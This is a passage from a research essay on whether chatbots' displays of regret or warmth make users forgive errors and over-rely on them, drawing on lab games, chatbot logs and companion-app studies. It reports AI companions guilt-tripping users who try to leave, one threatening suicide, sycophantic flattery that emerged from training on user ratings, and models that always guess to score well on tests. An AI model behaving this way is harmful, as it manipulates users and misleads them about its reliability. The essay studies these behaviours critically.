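Users may forgive quickly and judge each new answer afresh, but the logs don't record which answers were wrong. Some users may have challenged a correct answer, and others may have received a good correction and had no reason to stay wary. The study also leaves out anyone who gave up on the chatbot after a bad answer, because it includes only answers that received a reply.

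Biswas and Lin tested whether eleven features of an answer were linked to how users responded, but the features did not include an apology or a warm tone. When an answer used uncertain wording, users questioned it only slightly more. They were 10% more likely to check it and 4% more likely to challenge it, relative to accepting it. Together, the eleven features predicted users' responses poorly, scoring 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation predicted them a little better, at 0.592.

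Users may also accept an answer because it is hard to check. Nearly a third of the answers appeared to invoke research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address.

The classifications are uncertain. One human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels. Nobody measured how many cases the model missed or whether a second reviewer would have agreed. Researchers could use the same logs to test whether users challenge a chatbot less after it apologises, but they would need to judge whether the corrected answers were right.

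### Companion apps and people who try to leave

Companion apps sell emotional connection, so their users have more reason than most to care what a chatbot seems to feel. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. Five popular apps tried to keep the user from leaving in an average of 37% of their replies, for example by appealing to guilt. A sixth app, designed for wellbeing, never did this. GPT-4o played the user, so the test measured the apps' behaviour, not people's reactions to it.

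In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When Jessie replied with an ordinary farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages. When Jessie replied "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", they sent 0.93. When Jessie said it wanted to say one more thing, they sent 3.60.

In every group, anger helped explain why people sent more messages, and curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain the extra messages. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely. A company that judged these pleas by the number of messages people sent afterward would count angry and polite replies alike as successes.

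The pleas could also drive users away later. In another experiment, 1,137 people imagined receiving one of the messages and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the plea of need, and 43 after the "one more thing" message, which didn't differ significantly from the neutral goodbye. An obvious emotional appeal seems to put people off, while a subtler tactic can hold their attention without the same effect. However, participants only reported what they would do with an imaginary app, and Jessie hadn't failed or deceived anyone before the goodbye.

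Chen and Hiniker (2026) found more extreme pressure in longer relationships. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, they used diaries and interviews to study 16 young adults with romantic AI companions. The companions coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship. Someone who stays after that may be acting out of worry or guilt rather than trust.

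### When a company changes the companion

In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic role play without warning, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Companions that had flirted with users now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321.

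These figures show anger and grief but not how many people left. Someone who asks for a refund may keep the app, and someone who deletes it may never post about it. The data also end before late March, when Replika let people who had joined before February restore their old companions. Many complaints were about losing a paid feature, so they can't isolate the effect of losing an expressive partner.

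De Freitas and colleagues tested the offer to restore a companion in a separate experiment with 320 users of companion apps. People imagined an update that made their companion cold towards them, then rated how much they would mourn it. The average rating was 51 out of 100 without the option to go back and 39 with it. When the companion hadn't changed, the averages were 8 and 16, respectively. Restoring the old companion would repair the damage, unlike an apology from the new one, but the offer didn't remove all the distress.

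Other Replika users complained of the opposite problem, unwanted sexual advances from their companion. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) quotes one reviewer who told the company, "You used sex to sell your app and then denied it." Reviewers describe feeling disappointed and misled, but their reviews can't show whether a caring manner had kept people using the app longer.

Something similar happened with a general-purpose chatbot in August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT and then restored it for paying users after protests. The following month, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had chosen. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from regular use in ChatGPT 641 days after its release.

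People wanted GPT-4o back partly because they were attached to it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts about the model and found that 27% expressed some kind of emotional attachment. Other users had built their work around it or objected to losing the choice to use it. One user called it a partner in their creative business, which could describe affection, practical dependence or both.

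Users also described the replacement models as cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint across several generations of the model and found no support for it. Users may have been reacting to an unfamiliar style, so their attachment may be a poor guide to how the models behaved.

Some people kept their affection for the companion but lost trust in the company. One person interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) spent a stressful week trying to get a companion back after an update to the app Kindroid, and remained wary that the company might delete it. Lemkin similarly said his complaint was with Replit the company, not the app. If this is common, an expressive character could keep people's goodwill after a failure while the company takes the blame, though nobody appears to have tested this.

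There is even less evidence about faces and voices. No published field study appears to have followed users of a voice or avatar assistant after it made an error or deceived them. The nearest evidence comes from another imagined update in De Freitas and colleagues' research on Replika. People thought a companion that lost its facial expressions had changed less than one that turned cold or stopped erotic role play.

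## How the laboratory differs from real use

Little evidence about expressive AI comes from real products, so predictions about it depend heavily on laboratory games. The table compares everyday use of a chatbot, avatar or robot with those games, mainly the one Oudah and Wooders ran and the scripted versions of it.

| | In the games | In real use | Likely effect on forgiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
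| Source of the expression | Players' own faces, or a few fixed patterns | A developer's choices and training | More, unless users discount it |
| Discovery of failures | After every round | Often late or never | Less to forgive, but reliance continues |
| What the partner can lose | Points, real or supposed | Nothing for the machine, perhaps a customer for the company | Less, if users think about it |
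| Ways to respond | Retaliate, but not leave | Check, complain, switch or quit | Less, unless leaving is costly |
| Stakes | A dollar or two a round | From nothing to serious harm | Less among careful users |
| Length | Minutes | Minutes to years | Unclear |
| People | Mostly students and online recruits | Anyone | Possibly more |
| Outcome measured | Cooperation or stated trust | Reliance | Unclear |

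The last column contains predictions, and the evidence behind them varies a lot.

### Who chooses the expression

In Oudah and Wooders's game, software read the players' faces live. A company that sells an expressive machine can instead choose the machine's expressions in advance, try them on millions of users, and keep the ones that work best. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes ChatGPT's default personality as something the company designed, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

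Training can also favour emotional expression that nobody chose. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o that April made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this reward probably made the problem worse. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

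Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a similar problem with user approval at another company. They looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than usual. They also tested a preference model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the more distorting answer.

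Developers can also reward emotional language directly. *RLVER* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with scores based on emotion, where the model learns to produce whatever scores higher. The instructions told the model to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. Models that planned each reply first more reliably found highly empathetic approaches, while the others tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you".

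None of this work measured apologies, so there is no direct evidence that training on approval makes apologies warmer or more frequent. The preferences that Ashktorab and colleagues recorded suggest that such training would favour an explanation after a wrong reservation time and sympathy after biased advice.

Changing how a model expresses itself can also change how often it is wrong. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's answers in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content, then trained five models on the result. Error rates on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When users said they were sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. They also trained two of the models on cold, neutral versions of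 the same conversations, and these did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth itself seems to have caused the extra errors. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

The games and most chatbot experiments miss this problem because they keep the machine's behavior the same. If a neutrally worded chatbot gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, Yazan and colleagues' experiment comparing neutral and warm wording suggests that people would accept about 7 of the wrong answers. They would accept about 11 if the wording were warm and the error rate stayed the same, and about 14 if the warmth also raised the error rate to 27%. This combines two unrelated studies, so the exact numbers mean little, but clearly an experiment that keeps the answers the same could understate the harm.

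Users who know that a company chose an agent's emotional expressions have a reason to discount them, although experimental results conflict on how much it matters whether people believe their partner is human. My guess is that selecting expressions to win people back still makes forgiveness more likely than it was in the games, where nobody had tuned the expressions for that purpose.

### Failures that nobody notices

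A player in a laboratory game learns after every round whether the partner defected, while a chatbot's user may not discover a false answer for weeks, if ever.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in a chatbot's answers and had 77 people use it for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. They measured reliance by the extent to which the errors ended up in people's finished work. Some of the people who relied on it heavily hesitated over an answer and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, then accepted the error anyway. The study may exaggerate overreliance, because the researchers told people to use the chatbot and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it.

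Unnoticed errors can raise trust even when a chatbot expresses no emotion. If it gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and the user notices only 5 of the errors, it will seem to be right 95% of the time, and the user will keep relying on it without having forgiven any errors.

People presumably notice more errors in some tasks than in others. Faulty code often fails to run, while a wrong date in an essay is easy to miss. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned answers unusually often in 14% of the longer conversations about technical help, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. However, users may question technical answers for reasons other than noticing errors.

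In real use, a chatbot's apology can also reveal an error the user hasn't spotted, so honest regret may lower trust compared with silence. This can't happen in a game where the partner's defection is already on the screen and regret can only soften its effect. Sen and Lee's study of the self-correcting chatbot couldn't compare apology with silence, because every group heard about the error. If silence does earn better ratings, training on approval will favour chatbots that apologise only when a user complains.

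### Nothing to lose, and somewhere else to go

In Oudah and Wooders's game, the threat of retaliation gives even a selfish player a reason to return to cooperation, and gives the partner a reason to expect that return. A chatbot, by contrast, loses nothing when a user leaves, although the company behind it may lose a customer.

Training could provide a substitute. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examines ten popular tests of language models and finds that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". A wrong answer therefore scores no worse than "I don't know", and a model gets its best score by always guessing. The paper proposes telling models that wrong answers carry a penalty. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) means that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above *t*. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points.

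People who consider what a machine stands to lose would probably forgive it less readily than they would a human player. No experiment with an expressive agent appears to have varied what the agent stands to lose, so it isn't clear whether people consider it.

Players in the game also had to keep the same partner, though they could retaliate. In the earlier example with two types of partner, a show of regret raises the chance that a defector is cooperative from 18% to 46%. A new partner has a 60% chance of being cooperative, so a player who could switch would still do better by switching. Forgiveness should therefore be rarer where people can easily switch partners.

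People may return to an AI agent without forgiving it, because leaving isn't always easy. Jason Lemkin went back to Replit partly because he already knew the app, and someone who gives up a companion app may lose months of shared history.

The closest a user can come to retaliating against a chatbot is to give it a bad rating. If the developer uses ratings in training, a thumbs-down might change the chatbot's later behaviour more than a defection changes a scripted player's. But users can only penalise the failures they notice, and they may give a thumbs-up to a pleasant answer with a hidden error.

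### When a better impression leads to a worse bet

The stakes in the game were small. Players could earn a bonus of up to about $52, based on two rounds chosen at random from at least 30. Each round was worth at most about $26 and had at most a one in 15 chance of counting, so the difference between its best and worst results was worth less than $2 on average. Forgiving was also a good bet, because a chance of about 6% that the partner would resume cooperating was enough to justify it.

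Relying on a chatbot can be a much worse bet. Say that a correct answer gains the user 1, a false one costs *L*, and ignoring the answer gains nothing. If *p* is the chance that the answer is correct, relying on it pays when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, or *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

This is the penalty rule for language models, solved for the threshold instead of the penalty. The threshold is 50% when *L* is 1 and about 95% when *L* is 20.

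Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and its user knows this. After a mistake, the chatbot expresses regret, which leads the user to believe it is right 96% of the time, even though its behavior hasn't changed.

| Cost of a false answer | Belief needed to rely | Relies at 80%? | Relies at 96%? | True average result of relying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | Yes | Yes | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | Yes | Yes | +0.2 |
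| 10 | 91% | No | Yes | −1.2 |
| 20 | 95% | No | Yes | −3.2 |
| 50 | 98% | No | No | −9.2 |

If a correct answer gains the user 1 and a false one loses 20, the user expects to gain 0.16 per answer but actually loses 3.2 on average. The display harms users when a false answer loses them between 4 and 24 times what a correct one gains. Below that range, users still benefit on average from relying on the chatbot, and above it, even a reassured user will check.

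A rise from 80% to 96% is large, multiplying the odds by six, from 4:1 to 24:1, but a guilty face had about the same effect when people estimated the odds that de Melo's imagined partners would cooperate. People's choices in the games changed much less, and the same could be true of chatbot users.

A chatbot's show of regret can also help the user. A user who wrongly thinks the chatbot is right only 60% of the time will ignore it when a false answer means a loss of 3. If the show of regret raises that estimate to 80%, the user starts relying on the chatbot and gains 0.2 per answer on average.

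Careful users should become less forgiving as the stakes rise. But Yazan and colleagues found that checking seemed to be mainly a personal habit, so some people may accept medical advice as casually as a film recommendation. No experiment appears to have varied both the stakes and a machine's display of regret.

### Longer relationships and a wider range of people

Over months of use, people have more opportunities to learn how a machine behaves, and the robot studies suggest that they become less willing to give it another chance after repeated failures. They also have time to become attached to it.

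*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) gives some evidence of attachment. The researchers varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users and recorded whether people said goodbye to it, which they treated as a sign of attachment. Relationship-seeking affected whether people said goodbye among those who used the model repeatedly (p = 0.003) but not among those who used it once (p = 0.842). The researchers didn't assign people to the two groups at random, and many people also said goodbye to the versions that most avoided a relationship. Still, a single session could miss an effect that takes weeks to develop.

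The participants are also unusual. Oudah and Wooders's players were students with an average age of 20, and the webcam software ruled out anyone with glasses or a thick beard. Who takes part matters because Esterwood and Robert found that apologies did more to protect trust among people who thought a robot could feel.

Students may be less likely than older people to see a machine as human-like. In an earlier part of their research, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries talk to a text chatbot and rate it from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely human-like). The published figures imply that ratings rose with age until the late forties and then fell, and that a 48-year-old rated the chatbot about half a point higher than a 20-year-old did.

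Ratings also averaged 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. If people who find a chatbot more human-like also think it feels more, then experiments on students, or on people in the United States and Japan, may understate how forgiving other users would be. That link is plausible, but human-like design didn't make people entrust more points to the chatbot in Schimmelpfennig's main experiment.

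### Whether games and questionnaires predict reliance

The games measure cooperation and most of the robot studies measure stated trust, but the harm in real use comes from acting on a false answer. Stated trust can be a poor guide to whether people will do that. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports that students trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, partly because of social barriers to asking an expert. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. An agent's sad face could raise its trust score without affecting any of these reasons for relying on it.

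*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-question trust scale whose scores changed with a system's trustworthiness and predicted whether people intended to rely on it. Intending to rely on a system is different from relying on it. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that a person's general tendency to trust didn't predict reliance on AI. In that paper's own experiment, participants report their trust after each decision, to test whether it predicts if they accept the AI's advice on the next one.

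Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, tested whether people's choices in economic games predict their behaviour outside the laboratory. Participants played seven games, including one in which they could entrust up to £10 to a stranger. On another day, as they left the laboratory, the same people had a chance to give money or help someone. Their choices in the games did not significantly explain any of this behaviour.

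*Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports an average correlation of only 0.14 between behaviour in games and behaviour outside the laboratory, though other studies have found stronger links. At 0.14, games explain about 2% of the variation in outside behaviour. *Trusting the trust game* is more encouraging. In a representative sample of 1,052 people in the UK, those who trusted more in the game also said that they trusted people more in general. But this compares the game with questionnaire answers, not with behaviour outside the laboratory.

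These results are less damaging to the research on expressive agents than they may seem. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez tested generosity and helpfulness, not whether people would trust someone who had let them down, and people played each game only once. A low correlation also shows only that a game poorly predicts which people will be generous elsewhere. If a display of regret made everyone 10 percentage points more forgiving in both the laboratory and real use, the effect would carry over fully, even if the most forgiving players weren't the most forgiving users.

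Wang and Navarro-Martinez also tested more realistic versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to share with another. They compared people's choices in the game with what they later gave to a charity collector in a university square. The correlation rose sharply as the researchers added a recipient in real need, money that players had earned, and face-to-face contact. The correlation with a second behaviour, looking up volunteering opportunities, didn't rise. An experiment on expressive AI would probably predict real behaviour better if it copied a particular product's tasks, consequences of error and opportunities to leave, but results for a travel assistant might still be a poor guide to behaviour with a companion app.
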